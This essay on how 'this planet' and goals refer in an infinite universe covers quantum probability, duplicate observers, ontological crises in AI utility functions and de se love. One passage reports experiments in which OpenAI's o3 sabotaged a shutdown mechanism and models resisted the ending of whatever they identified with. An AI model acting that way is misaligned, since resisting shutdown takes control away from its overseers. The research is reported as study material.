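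Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, argues that this form of the rule breaks down when an observer has identical copies. Suppose there are two copies, at places A and B, and each is about to make a measurement with two possible results, 1 and 2. Page considers quantum states of the form

|ψ⟩ = b₁₂|12⟩ + b₂₁|21⟩,

where |12⟩ means that the copy at A gets 1 and the copy at B gets 2, and |21⟩ means the reverse. The squared sizes of b₁₂ and b₂₁ add up to 1.

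If the squared size of b₁₂ is 0.9, the Born rule gives the copy at A a 90% chance of getting 1 and the copy at B a 10% chance. An observer who knows whether she is at A or B can apply the rule directly, but one who doesn't know needs a figure between the two. Page assumes this figure is a weighted average, with a positive weight for each place. With equal weights, it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%.

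No fixed projection operator can give such averages for every state of this form. The two copies always get opposite results, so their chances of getting 1 add up to 100%, and a weighted average of those chances can never be 0% or 100%. But every projection operator gives a probability of 0% or 100% in at least one of these states. If the probability varies between states, it is exactly 100% in one of them. If it is the same in every state, it is either 0% or 100% throughout.

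An earlier paper, *The Born Rule Dies* (2009), compares the two points of view to those of a bird and a frog. The Born rule works for a bird that can see the whole universe, but not for frogs that may have many exact copies.

Page describes three possible replacements, which can give very different answers. Suppose a universe is equally likely to be small or large. The small one has 10 places where an observation could occur, and observers at all of them get result 1. The large one has 100 such places, but only 20 have observers, who all get result 2. The rule Page calls volume weighting uses the expected number of observations of each result. These numbers are 5 for result 1 and 10 for result 2, so result 1 has a probability of one third. Volume averaging uses the expected share of places where each result occurs. These shares are 50% and 10%, so the probability of result 1 is five sixths.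 Observational averaging uses the expected share of actual observations that have each result. This is 50% for both, so the probability is one half. Page notes that this ambiguity arises even in a finite universe, so it doesn't come only from dividing infinity by infinity.

Cooperman (2010), in *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology*, replies that Page defined the Born rule too narrowly. Modern quantum theory also allows generalized measurements, which experimenters commonly perform and whose operators need not represent yes-or-no questions. For Page's two copies, Cooperman writes down an operator for result 1 that gives 100% if both copies get 1, 50% if only one does, and 0% if neither does. These are the probabilities Page wanted, and they follow from the generalized rule.

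The reply removes the threat to quantum theory, but the 50% comes from a separate principle that the two copies should count equally, which Cooperman accepts and builds into the operator. So Page and Cooperman both need an assumption about how likely an observer is to be each copy. Both also allow that the copies are at different places, even if the observers can't tell which place is theirs. Page says the copies may differ "globally by their different locations", so his argument gives no reason to deny that each observer's "here" picks out one place.

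### Probabilities as shares of copies

Aguirre and Tegmark (2010), in *Born in an Infinite Universe*, accept Page's argument and try to turn it to their advantage. They suppose that many identical observers each measure the spin of an identical particle, which can come out "up" or "down". If there are two observers and each has a 90% chance of getting up, there is an 81% chance that both do and an 18% chance that only one does. You could be either observer, so combining the Born rule with a count of observers gives you a 0.81 + 0.18 × ½ = 90% chance of getting up, which is the ordinary answer.

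As the number of copies grows, the share of copies with each result can take the place of probability. The quantum state of N copies combines many possible lists of results. The lists in which the share of ups is far from the Born probability have very little amplitude in total. The part of the state in which the share is off by more than ε has a squared size of at most 2e^(−2ε²N). This bound is about four billionths for 1,000 copies and an allowed error of ten percentage points, and zero for infinitely many copies. If one ignores the part with zero size, every remaining list has the shares of ups and downs given by the Born rule.

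Aguirre and Tegmark conclude that quantum probabilities are the fractions of real observers in infinite space who see each outcome. This is the same kind of limiting frequency that Knobe and colleagues used for planets with life. Before a measurement, an observer is then uncertain about which of these observers they are. Aguirre and Tegmark used a quantum measurement to decide whose name would come first on their paper, so on their account Tegmark's name comes first in exactly half of the otherwise indistinguishable worlds.

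This would also help Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch. Ten measurements that can each come out up or down produce 1,024 branches. Even if the chance of up is one in a thousand, most of these branches contain roughly equal numbers of ups and downs, so supporters have to say that the observers in them somehow count for less. In Aguirre and Tegmark's infinite space, all observers are equally real, and only one in a thousand sees up.

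Their account has gaps, some of which they discuss. Ignoring the part with zero size seems to require assuming that size measures how much a part matters, which is close to assuming the Born rule. The infinite space is also supposed to come from inflation, which depends on quantum processes whose probabilities then need explaining too.

The most important open question for the meaning of "this planet" is one that Aguirre and Tegmark raise: whether it is meaningful to label identical systems that lie far beyond one another's horizons. If it isn't, it is unclear what an observer is uncertain about when she wonders which copy she is. But if each place does have its own label, the observer at a given place gets the result "up" in some of the remaining lists and "down" in others, so learning her place would not tell her the result. It is therefore doubtful that all quantum uncertainty is uncertainty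 about where one is. The simpler claim that each observer is somewhere, and refers to that place when she says "here", doesn't depend on how this question is settled.

### One thinker with many bodies

Paul Tappenden rejects an assumption shared by Putnam, Page and Tegmark, that two bodies exactly alike must belong to two thinkers. *A Metaphysics for Semantic Internalism* (Tappenden 2011) argues that the case for externalism rests on this assumption and that the assumption may be false. Tappenden proposes instead that all the doubles together have one mind, a view he later called Unitary Mind. On this view, what appear to be infinitely many women thinking about their planet above Lisbon are one woman, who is on all the hills at once.

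Tappenden quotes Leibniz, who asked in 1704 why two people living the same life on two similar and immensely distant spheres should not be "one and the same person".

A single thinker needs a single planet to think about, and that planet can't be all the Earths added together. If the woman holds a 100-gram apple, two copies of it would weigh 200 grams together, but she correctly says that her apple weighs 100. Tappenden (2023), in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction*, therefore proposes that the objects around her are sets. Although mathematicians normally treat sets as abstract, Tappenden holds that a set of physical objects can itself be physical, and that it has the properties all its members share, except those that logic excludes, such as how many members it has. Every apple in the set is green and weighs 100 grams, so the set, which is her apple, is also green and weighs 100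 grams.

The same rule applies to statements about location. In Tappenden's example, Hydra says that she is 5,205 kilometres from the North Pole. Her body is a set of bodies and her North Pole is a set of poles. Her statement is true because each body is 5,205 kilometres from the pole on its own planet. On this account "I", "here" and "this planet" each refer to a single object, as they do on the ordinary view, but that object includes every copy.

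Where the copies differ without affecting her mind, her world is indefinite. In Tappenden's version of Twin Earth, Oscar and Toscar are two bodies of one man, Scar, and the liquid Scar drinks is neither definitely H₂O nor definitely XYZ. When he tests it, the two bodies get different results, and Scar splits into two people. Similarly, if an asteroid were approaching only some of the Earths, then until the news reached the woman, it would be indefinite whether an asteroid was approaching her planet. She would then split into a woman who had heard the news and a woman who had not, and each one's "this planet" would refer only to the planets in her own group.

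Before such a split, "my planet next year" could refer equally well to either of two planets. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) uses imaginary humans who reproduce by dividing into two identical copies to argue that "my" can become ambiguous when people branch, even without quantum theory. Tappenden applies an account from the philosopher Ted Sider to Scar, who divides into Oscar and Toscar. Scar is not identical to either of them, since they are two different people, but it is true that he will be Oscar and also true that he will be Toscar.

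In his 2011 and 2016 papers, Tappenden favored the idea that duplicates share one mind mainly because it would let internalism survive Putnam's example. Scar's thoughts about water can depend entirely on what is in his heads, because before the test there aren't two men with different thoughts. A shared mind would also rule out philosophical zombies, which are beings physically identical to us but without conscious experience. If your exact double shares your mind, it can't lack your experiences. In 2023 Tappenden used the idea as the basis for an account of quantum mechanics. If the things around an observer are sets, an electron with no definite path can be a set of particles that each follow a definite path.

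Nick Bostrom rejected the idea because he thought it would be very odd if what your brain produces depended strongly on brains in distant galaxies that have no causal connection with it. Tappenden answers that the members of a set don't need to be causally connected.

Bostrom's other objection concerns evidence. In a large enough universe, some observers will by bad luck measure the temperature of the microwave background as 3.1 degrees above absolute zero instead of the correct 2.7. Normally we can say that such observers are rare. But if all observers with the same experience are one observer, there is one who sees 2.7 and one who sees 3.1, and neither is rarer. Tappenden replies that the original observer's body is a set that splits into parts of very different sizes, whose relative sizes are the probabilities.

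That reply works better for an infinite space than for a finite one. In 2016 Tappenden held that the proportions in a large finite collection would be close to the probabilities, but his *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Quantum Mechanics* (2023) holds that only infinite sets can have probability measures. He imagines that you go to sleep in one cubicle while someone makes copies of your body in two others. A blue light will come on in your cubicle and a green light in the other two. Someone who counts bodies would expect blue with probability one third. On Tappenden's view, one observer will see blue and one will see green, so it can seem reasonable to expect each equally, and adding more green cubicles makes no difference. By the same reasoning, a large but finite number of correct thermometers would not make 2.7 more likely than 3.1, and Bostrom's objection would stand.

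Boltzmann brains are a further problem for Unitary Mind. If matching brains always share one mind, then a Boltzmann brain that matched the woman's for a moment would be one of her brains, and it would have no planet under it. By Tappenden's rule about shared properties, it would then be indefinite whether she was standing on anything. He could require the surroundings to match as well, but that would make her mind depend on something outside her head, which he wanted to avoid.

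Tappenden shows that exact likeness leaves more than one way to count thinkers. His way offers a defence of internalism and a new interpretation of quantum mechanics, but it requires physical sets, indefinite liquids and people who split when they read the news. Anyone who doesn't think the benefits justify accepting these has good reason to keep the ordinary view, on which each woman refers to her own planet.

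### "This life" in a history that repeats

Statistical recurrence adds little to the problem, since a later copy of Earth is as separate from the woman as a distant one. Strict recurrence is harder for the causal account, because each cycle may help to cause the next. The Stoics thought that the fire between worlds contained the causes of everything to come, so on their theory earlier Earths are among the causes of what anyone thinks now. If any causal link were enough to fix the reference, "this planet" would refer to all those earlier Earths too. The link has to be through perception, or through records and reports within the same cycle.

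The gods in Nemesius's account are an exception, since they survive the fire and remember. A god who watched Socrates in the last cycle and is watching him now may think, "This man will drink hemlock." In that context, "this man" refers to the man the god is watching now. If the returning Socrates is a different man, the god's memory is of the earlier one, and it helps only because it happens to describe the present one too.

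"This life" is also ambiguous: it can mean the stretch of events in the present cycle or the life that returns in every cycle. Similarly, a concertgoer who says "I love this song" may mean the performance she is hearing or the song itself, which the band will play again tomorrow. When Nietzsche's demon says you will live this life again, he must mean the life that returns, because the events in one cycle happen only once.

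The two meanings usually lead to the same result. If the woman wants this life to include a year in Japan, she gets what she wants on both readings or on neither, because either every cycle includes that year or none does. The results differ when she cares about how many times this life happens or whether it ends. If she wants this life to happen only once, she will get her wish if she means the present cycle, but not if she means the life that returns. Someone in constant pain might be relieved that this life will end, and the demon's news would take away that relief only if "this life" meant the one that comes back.

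If time is a loop, there is only one cycle, and both meanings of "this planet" refer to the same thing. Tappenden's proposal would give nearly the same result for an endless line of cycles. It does not require a thinker's bodies to exist at the same time, so one woman could have a body in every cycle. The cycles never diverge, so she would never split, and she would have no later life to look forward to or dread apart from the one she was already living.

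## How a goal stated as a description spreads to every copy

A person can refer to her own planet as the one she is standing on, but people also write goals down, such as in a charity's charter or a computer program. Suppose a program ranks possible futures by the welfare of "the Earth", and its programmers assumed there was only one. The program later adopts a model of the universe that contains infinitely many Earths. Its goal now has several possible meanings, and under most of them the goal is about every copy.

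Decision theorists represent a goal as a utility function, which gives a number to each state of the world. With one Earth, the function can be as simple as U = w, where w is the Earth's welfare on some scale. A model with many Earths has a list of welfare levels, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and U = w gives no score to a list. Many other functions do, including the lowest entry, the highest entry, the sum and the average. These four all equal w when the list has one entry, which is the only case U = w covered, so U = w gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

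Researchers who study artificial agents call this an ontological crisis. The agent replaces its ontology, or model of what exists, and its goal is no longer well defined. Wei Dai writes in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that we have little idea how to carry a utility function over to the states of a new model. Dai thinks people mostly keep their old picture of the world and their old goals, and add rules of thumb for when to consult the new physics. That is good enough for everyday human decisions, but an agent that calculates everything from its new model needs a way to translate its goal into that model's terms.

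Duplicates raise at once three of the open problems listed in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they model. These are ontological crises, how an agent should include itself in its model, and how it should reason about the number of copies of itself.

### Five ways to extend the goal

The main candidates are these:

- The agent's own Earth: the score is the welfare of the planet connected to the agent, and no other planet counts.
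- At least one Earth: one Earth in good condition is enough, so the score is the welfare of the best-off Earth.
- The worst-off Earth: every Earth has to be in good condition, so the score is the lowest welfare on the list.
- The sum: the score is the total welfare of all the Earths.
- The average: the score is the welfare per Earth.

Scoring the agent's own Earth keeps the goal anchored to that planet. The other four extensions make the goal descriptive, so it applies to every planet that fits the description "Earth". This happens whenever a goal picks out its object by description and the new model contains more than one thing that fits, even if nobody decided that distant planets matter.

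### One choice under each extension

Suppose an agent must choose between two ways of running its planet. Option A gives a welfare of 60 for certain. Option B gives 150 or 0 at even odds, where 0 means the planet becomes uninhabitable. Assume that all the copies face this choice and choose alike, and that each planet's outcome under B is independent of the others'. If they choose B, then, with probability 1, half of the Earths end up at 150 and half at 0, and there are infinitely many of each.

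An agent that cares only about its own Earth can weigh each result by its probability. If utility is the same as welfare, B is worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 0 = 75, so B is better than A, which is worth 60. A more cautious agent might use the square root of welfare as its utility, so that going from 0 to 60 adds about 7.75 and going from 60 to 150 adds only about 4.5. For this agent, A is worth about 7.75 and B is worth half of 12.25, or about 6.12, so A is better.

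| What the agent scores | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own Earth, utility equal to welfare | 60 | 75 | B |
| Its own Earth, square-root utility | 7.75 | 6.12 | A |
| The best-off Earth | 60 | 150 | B |
| Whether at least one Earth survives | yes | yes | tie |
| The worst-off Earth | 60 | 0 | A |
| The sum of welfare | infinite | infinite | tie |
| The average of welfare | 60 | 75 | B |
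| The average of square-root utilities | 7.75 | 6.12 | A |

The goal that at least one Earth survives is met whatever the agent does. Suppose a third option left each planet with only one chance in a trillion of surviving. Infinitely many Earths would still survive, because there are infinitely many of them. Even if an option were certain to destroy any planet where someone chose it, the goal would still be met if the copies could choose differently. Knobe and colleagues point out that whatever you choose, infinitely many people exactly like you will choose something else. An agent with this goal would therefore have no reason to protect its own planet.

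Scoring the worst-off Earth creates the opposite problem. Option A wins in the example only because nothing else can go wrong there. In a real universe, every Earth has some chance of being hit by a large enough asteroid, so some Earth is at 0 whatever anyone chooses. The goal of keeping every Earth habitable then always fails, and the agent's choice again makes no difference.

The two sums tie partly because ordinary arithmetic has only one positive infinity. Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinities of many sizes. He writes ω for 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so 2 + 2 + 2 + … is 2ω. An infinite sum corresponds to its sequence of running totals, and one sum is larger than another if its running total is ahead from some point on. After 10,000 Earths, option A has produced 600,000 units of welfare and option B has produced 750,000, give or take 7,500. B's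 lead grows in proportion to the number of Earths, while the variation from luck grows only with the square root of that number. With probability 1, B is therefore ahead from some point on, and Ord's method ranks it above A.

### Why the change can go unnoticed

The average gives exactly the same rankings as ordinary expected utility for one Earth. Suppose an option leads to result a with probability p and to result b otherwise. For a single Earth, its expected utility is

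p × u(a) + (1 − p) × u(b).

If infinitely many Earths take the same option and their outcomes are independent, a share p of them get a and the rest get b. Their average utility therefore equals the expected utility of a single Earth. This holds for any utility function, so the cautious agent chooses A whether it cares about its own Earth or about the average Earth.

The match holds even if the results on different Earths aren't independent. If one coin toss decided the result of B on every Earth, the average of the square-root utilities would be either 12.25 or 0, and its expected value would still be 6.12. An agent could therefore go from caring about one planet to caring about all of them without changing any of its choices, and neither the agent nor anyone watching it would notice.

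The order of the steps does matter. An agent that first averages welfare and then takes the square root gets √60 ≈ 7.75 for A and √75 ≈ 8.66 for B, so it chooses B. It would have seemed cautious when it believed in one Earth, but once it believed in infinitely many independent planets, it would accept an even chance of ruin on each of them, because chance would no longer affect the average.

The two goals also lead to different choices when copies can affect one another. In an example from the discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?*, an agent has just been copied, and one copy can either take one unit of pleasure for itself or give two units to the other copy. It takes the one unit if its goal is its own pleasure, but gives the other copy two if its goal is the average pleasure of both copies.

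Copies of a computer program can face such a choice, though copies of Earth beyond one another's horizons never do. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, considers what happens if someone copies an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) out of a laboratory. If the AI's goals are about "me" or "this", the copies are separate agents, and their success or failure doesn't matter to the original. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already avoided shutdown did so more often after a warning that they would never run again. The paper takes this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies, though the warning may simply have made the shutdown more prominent.

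*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests this more directly by giving models different ideas of what they are. Some versions identify with their weights, model family, goal or preferences, all of which can exist in many places at once. Another identifies only with the present instance. The models resisted the ending of whatever they identified with. In another scenario, experimenters tell a model that an identical deployment is running elsewhere and test whether it accepts that deployment as a substitute. The paper predicts that every version should accept except the one that identifies with the present instance. In these experiments, researchers can set how far a goal reaches by describing the self differently, and this has visible effects.

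### Averaging over infinitely many Earths

One can define the average in the same way as the limiting frequency of planets with life, by averaging over the N(R) Earths inside a sphere of radius R and letting the sphere grow without end:

average = lim (R → ∞) of [w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N(R)] / N(R).

If each entry is 1 for a habitable Earth and 0 for any other, the result is the limiting frequency of habitable Earths. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) describes this way to make sense of average welfare in an infinite population. It requires that the limit exist and be the same for every starting place.

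The limit doesn't always exist. Suppose Earths lie along a line, with one good Earth, then two bad ones, four good ones, eight bad ones, and so on. As the count moves outwards, the share of good Earths keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. If each Earth has the same independent chance of being good, such a pattern has probability zero, and the share approaches a limit.

The starting place makes no difference in an infinite random space because large spheres centred on different places overlap almost completely. If two spheres of radius R have centres a distance d apart, about 3d/(4R) of each sphere lies outside the other. That fraction is less than a tenth of one per cent when R is a thousand times d, and it shrinks towards zero as R grows.

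Counting in a different order can give a different answer. In Tegmark's example, half of the whole numbers are even when they are counted in the usual order. But if they are sorted digit by digit, as a word processor might do, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 come first, and the share of even numbers approaches 100 per cent.

The ranking of A and B can change in the same way. If everyone chooses B, a list with two lucky Earths for every unlucky one never runs out of either and has an average of 100. A list with two unlucky Earths for every lucky one has an average of 50, which makes B worse than A. Both lists include every planet exactly once, in the same condition.

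Sums are even more sensitive. For one Earth, moving the zero of the welfare scale doesn't affect the choice. If the zero moved up to 70, A would give −10, B would give 80 or −70, and B would still be better by 15 on average. But for infinitely many Earths, B would then give infinitely many positive and negative numbers, whose total can head towards plus or minus infinity depending on the order in which we add them.

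Counting outwards through space is a natural choice, since the planets are laid out that way, but someone still has to specify it as part of the goal. *Infinite utility* (2021) notes that many extensions of utilitarianism to infinite worlds depend on the order of things in space and time. They also typically give different results depending on whether one adds up welfare by person or by moment. Ord's version for space needs a starting point for the count, and he accepts that physical space seems to have no special one.

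### The measure problem

Tegmark considers the problem mild and treatable within one infinite space, but severe when the universes are disconnected, as the bubbles of eternal inflation are. No sphere can grow from one bubble into the next, so there is no obvious order for counting the bubbles. Physicists have to choose a measure, a rule for weighting the different regions.

A simple measure is to count everything that happens before some cutoff time and then make the cutoff later and later. *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) explains that small details of how the cutoff is drawn have large effects on the result, because the volume of an inflating universe grows exponentially and so most events always lie close to the cutoff.

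Suppose that the number of new Earths doubles every million years, which is far slower than real inflation, and that all of them choose B. Half are unlucky and get their result at once, while the lucky half get theirs a million years later. At any cutoff, about half of all the Earths so far are less than a million years old, and the lucky ones among them have no result yet. The results before the cutoff therefore include twice as many failures as successes. This makes B's average 50, less than A's 60, however late the cutoff is. If success took ten million years, the average would be about 0.15.

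If new Earths appeared at a steady rate, the delay would matter less as the cutoff moved later, just as the edge of a sphere matters less as the sphere grows. Under exponential growth, the delay continues to matter because the newest events always make up a fixed share of the total.

There are also many ways to define the cutoff time across a universe whose parts expand at different rates, such as using clocks that travel with the matter or using the amount of expansion. *The Principle of Mediocrity* reports that the clocks performed poorly and that expansion was still viable. But *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) points out that expansion is a poor clock in regions that stop growing and contract. It also notes that another proposal, the lightcone time cutoff, overwhelmingly favours a negative cosmological constant, whereas ours appears to be positive.

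Observation can therefore rule out some measures, but it has not singled out one. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) finds no consensus on a natural measure. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) agrees that the measure problem is not fully solved, but says that most approaches lead to similar conclusions and that the problem is less severe when all regions end up in the same vacuum, with the same low-energy physics.

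An agent that wants to maximise the average could avoid most of this by counting only the Earths in its own bubble, where Knobe and colleagues' limit is well defined. But "my own bubble" is an anchor, so the goal would no longer be purely descriptive. Another response is to treat the weights as a matter of preference. *PSA*, which discusses measures over all possible realities, contrasts an objective measure with a "caring measure" that depends on what we value. If the weights depend on values, "maximise the average welfare of Earths" is incomplete as a goal until someone chooses the weights.

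### De Blanc's translation between models

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a systematic way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. His opening example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so if it switches to a quantum model without atoms, nothing in the new model fits the goal. Duplicates cause the opposite problem, because every copy fits a goal stated as a description.

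De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation. The translation, φ, is a table that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state s gets the score

U′(s) = sum over old states t of φ(t given s) × U(t).

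To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second table that translates old states into new ones. He wants each model to be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the answer back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions about observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the tables with the smallest total. He also requires that φ depend only on the structure of the models, so that renaming the states makes no difference.

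He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random tables and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, which are tables that no small change improves, and he kept the best of ten runs. In that run, the new ends match the old ends, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as we would hope.

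The middle square of the five matches the two inner squares of the old corridor equally well, so the fitted table divides it between them, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. When one new state resembles two old ones, the method averages their scores. If the old model had given the two inner squares scores of 0 and 10, the new middle square would score about 5.

If the new model contains copies of Earth, one object in the old model has several matches in the new one. Suppose the old model has a single planet, which is either habitable or not, and the new model has two such planets. If the agent's observations come only from planet 1, a translation that follows planet 1 should fit best, because it predicts those observations. The agent then cares about its own Earth. But if the observations depend on both planets equally, or the model doesn't show where the agent is, following planet 2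 fits just as well. The planets' names don't affect the fit, so the method has no basis for choosing between them. De Blanc gives no rule for exact ties, so in a program like his, the result would depend on the random starting tables.

One could break the tie by mixing the two translations equally. A state with one habitable planet and one dead planet would then score one half, as it does under the average extension. The agent would acquire a goal about every copy as a by-product of fitting a table. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is also too slow for large models and undefined for models with infinitely many states.

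More recent mathematics doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a linear ontology translation, a linear function that converts one way of describing each case into another. Suppose two Earths have matched in every case so far, so their scores w₁ and w₂ are equal. The old score w then equals w₁, w₂, their average, and any other mixture whose weights add up to 1. These are all exact linear translations for the cases so far. They give different scores only once the two Earths differ, which is when the agent needs to know which translation to use.

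### Anchoring the goal to the agent

The obvious way to stop a goal from spreading is to connect it to the agent, through its sensors or the events that produced it. The simplest version defines the goal entirely by what the agent perceives. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, tries to maximise the values it receives through a reward channel. A new cosmology doesn't change such a goal, because the agent's observations stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because a reward signal only stands in for the changes the designers want in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. An agent that wanted to see forests through its camera could be satisfied with a photograph of a forest.

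Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines the agent's goal in terms of the world. The agent learns a model from its observations, and its utility function contains specifications that pick out objects in that model. In an example from his *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent scores a point when its action equals "the environment variable that is not observed" in two of its observation variables. Exactly one variable in the agent's learned model fit this description, but Hibbard warns that other models might have none or several.

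In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai compares three designs for an agent that cares about itself. One, like AIXI, has a goal about its own perceptions. Another starts with a detailed description of itself in its utility function. The third begins by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Two of these designs fail when there are exact duplicates. A built-in description, however detailed, fits every duplicate. The agent that narrows its concern by observation drops near-duplicates as soon as they see something different, but it never drops an exact duplicate, because the duplicate has made all the same observations. Only the goal about perceptions clearly belongs to one agent, and it has the fault de Blanc described.

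Copying can also make an anchored goal unstable. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has not yet been copied and expects to become either copy with equal chance. It can expect half a unit if the copy that chooses takes one unit, and one unit if that copy gives two to the other. It therefore wants the copy that chooses to be generous, but it knows that a copy with an anchored goal will be selfish. This gives it a reason to rewrite its goal in advance to cover both copies.

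### Whether an anchor is only another description

Suppose a programmer writes the goal as "the welfare of the planet that produced the images in this camera's memory". The model contains infinitely many cameras with exactly those images in memory, each on its own Earth. Adding detail to a description doesn't help, because the duplicates share it. Once the anchor, here the camera, is written into the model, it becomes another description with infinitely many matches, and the same five extensions are available again.

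A careless definition can turn an anchored goal into a different goal. *Your existence is informative* considers possible worlds with two planets each, and notes that which planet counts as "this planet" in each world is a matter of definition. If "this planet" is defined as a planet with life in every world that has one, "this planet has life" is true in exactly the same worlds as "some planet has life". An agent that wanted to keep life on this planet would then want only that at least one planet have life, and in an infinite universe it would have nothing to do.

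The objection applies only if the anchor has to be a description inside the model. In the discussion of Dai's post, one commenter compares a goal about oneself to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its own storage to look. On another computer with different files, the same number leads to different data. Moving the whole computer doesn't change which data the number leads to. An agent's goal could similarly use a rule that starts from the agent's own sensors and follows their connections outwards to a planet, and the physical wiring would determine which planet that was. Every copy would have the same rule, but it would lead each copy to its own Earth.

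This is a good answer to what the goal is about, and it fits the causal and contextual accounts of how "this planet" refers. But the agent still has to predict how its planet will fare, and it may not know which of the matching Earths in its model is its own. If it doesn't, it has to divide its probability among them, and the expected welfare of its own Earth is a weighted average over them all. With equal weights, that average is 60 for option A and 75 for option B, the same as for an agent that cares about the average.

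An engineer who inspected the calculation might therefore conclude that the agent cared about every Earth, when it cared about only one and didn't know which. Probabilities of this kind don't settle the matter alone. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory Tech Report* makes the related point that the standard rules for assigning them are not enough to turn them into decisions. The measure problem can also return, because in eternal inflation the agent would need a rule for weighting the places where it might be. The agent doesn't need such a rule when physics gives the same odds everywhere, as with the even odds in option B, because it can use those odds without locating itself.

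An anchor that depends on wiring is also hard to pass on. If an agent on Earth builds a successor beside it, the instruction "protect the planet you are standing on" still refers to Earth. If it sends the same instruction to a machine on Mars, the machine will protect Mars. The agent could say "the third planet from the Sun" instead, but that is a description, and it picks out one planet only because both machines can see the same Sun.

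## Caring about this person rather than anyone like her

Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist choosing between working on his book and watching television. If they are right about the physics, infinitely many of his duplicates will finish the book and infinitely many will not, whatever he does tonight. They argue that whether his choice still matters depends on what he cares about.

A woman who wants to go jogging wants to go herself, rather than wanting people of some general type to go. Philosophers call this a *de se* concern, from the Latin for "about oneself". Many of her duplicates will go jogging, but that doesn't satisfy her desire if she stays on the sofa.

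Similarly, a father who sees his daughter crying runs to comfort her. Infinitely many girls exactly like her are crying for the same reason, and he can't reach any of them. Knobe and colleagues think he won't feel frustrated at helping only one member of an infinite population, because his daughter matters to him in a way no other girl can. He and the jogger have anchored goals, so duplicates don't change what they want or whether they get it.

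### Goldfinches and paintings

A donor gives money to the Audubon Society, an American bird charity, to increase the number of goldfinches in the world. If there are already infinitely many, another thousand won't increase the number. Someone who wants to increase total happiness in the universe has the same problem. Knobe and colleagues ask whether such people need the total to rise. The donor might be content to add some goldfinches without taking any away, or to have more of them around here, and both are still possible.

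She could also argue that the number of goldfinches may be finite. On one common view in biology, a species is a single line of descent. Birds on other planets share no ancestors with ours, so on this view they aren't goldfinches, even if they match ours exactly. But this argument helps her only if she cares about that line of descent. If she just likes small yellow birds that sing, she has the same reason to care about the distant ones.

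An art collector may prize a painting because nothing else like it exists anywhere. In an infinite universe she is wrong, as is a scientist who takes pride in being the only person ever to have had a certain insight. Knobe and colleagues ask whether it would be enough for the painting to be the only one of its kind within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs (a parsec is about 3.3 light-years). That distance in metres is a number with 117 digits, while Tegmark's estimate of the distance to the nearest copy of a person has about 10²⁹ digits. A painting contains less matter than a person, so its nearest copy should be closer than a person's, but still far beyond 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs. The collector can therefore still say that her painting is the only one of its kind within that distance. If she values it because Vermeer himself painted it, she has even less to worry about, since Vermeer's duplicates painted the matching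 ones.

### An exact double of a loved one

The father's case assumes that he loves a particular girl and not just her qualities. Philosophers test this by asking whether he would lose anything if his daughter were swapped for her duplicate while both girls were asleep. The girl at breakfast would have the same face, the same jokes and matching memories, and neither she nor the father would notice anything wrong.

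Robert Kraut's "Love De Re" (1986) compares love to proper names, and Grau (2010) defends the comparison in *Love and History*. Saul Kripke objected to the view that a name refers to whoever fits the description in the speaker's mind, because those descriptions are often wrong. Someone whose only belief about Chubby Checker is that he wrote "The Twist" is mistaken, but still refers to him, because their use of the name goes back to him through other people's use of it. Kraut thinks that love is likewise tied by its history to one person, whereas a word like "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description. If a man would transfer his love to anyone with the right qualities, he loves the qualities rather than a particular person.

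Grau also quotes a joke by the philosopher David Cockburn about what would follow if we loved whoever best fitted a description. A father who didn't know his son well might discover that some other boy fitted his idea of his son better. His distress over the sufferings of the boy who lives in his house would then have been misplaced.

Frankfurt (2000), in *Some Mysteries of Love*, contrasts love with charity. Someone who wants to help the sick could choose whom to help at random, because any sick person will do. For someone who loves, there is no equivalent substitute for the person loved. Frankfurt thinks the clearest example is parents' love for their small children. He loved his own children before he knew much about their characters, so his love was not a response to their merits. They are precious to him because he loves them. If that is right, having the same qualities doesn't entitle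 a duplicate to the same love, since those qualities didn't produce it.

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, disagreed. He imagined a woman, Mary Smith, using a machine to make a Replica of herself, and claimed that a man who loved Mary ought to love the Replica too. The Replica would seem to remember their whole relationship, whereas Mary's identical twin would not remember it and so could not take her place. Grau explains that, on this view, the past matters only for what it contributes to the present and future. Grau and Kraut think it also matters in itself which person the man had the relationship with.

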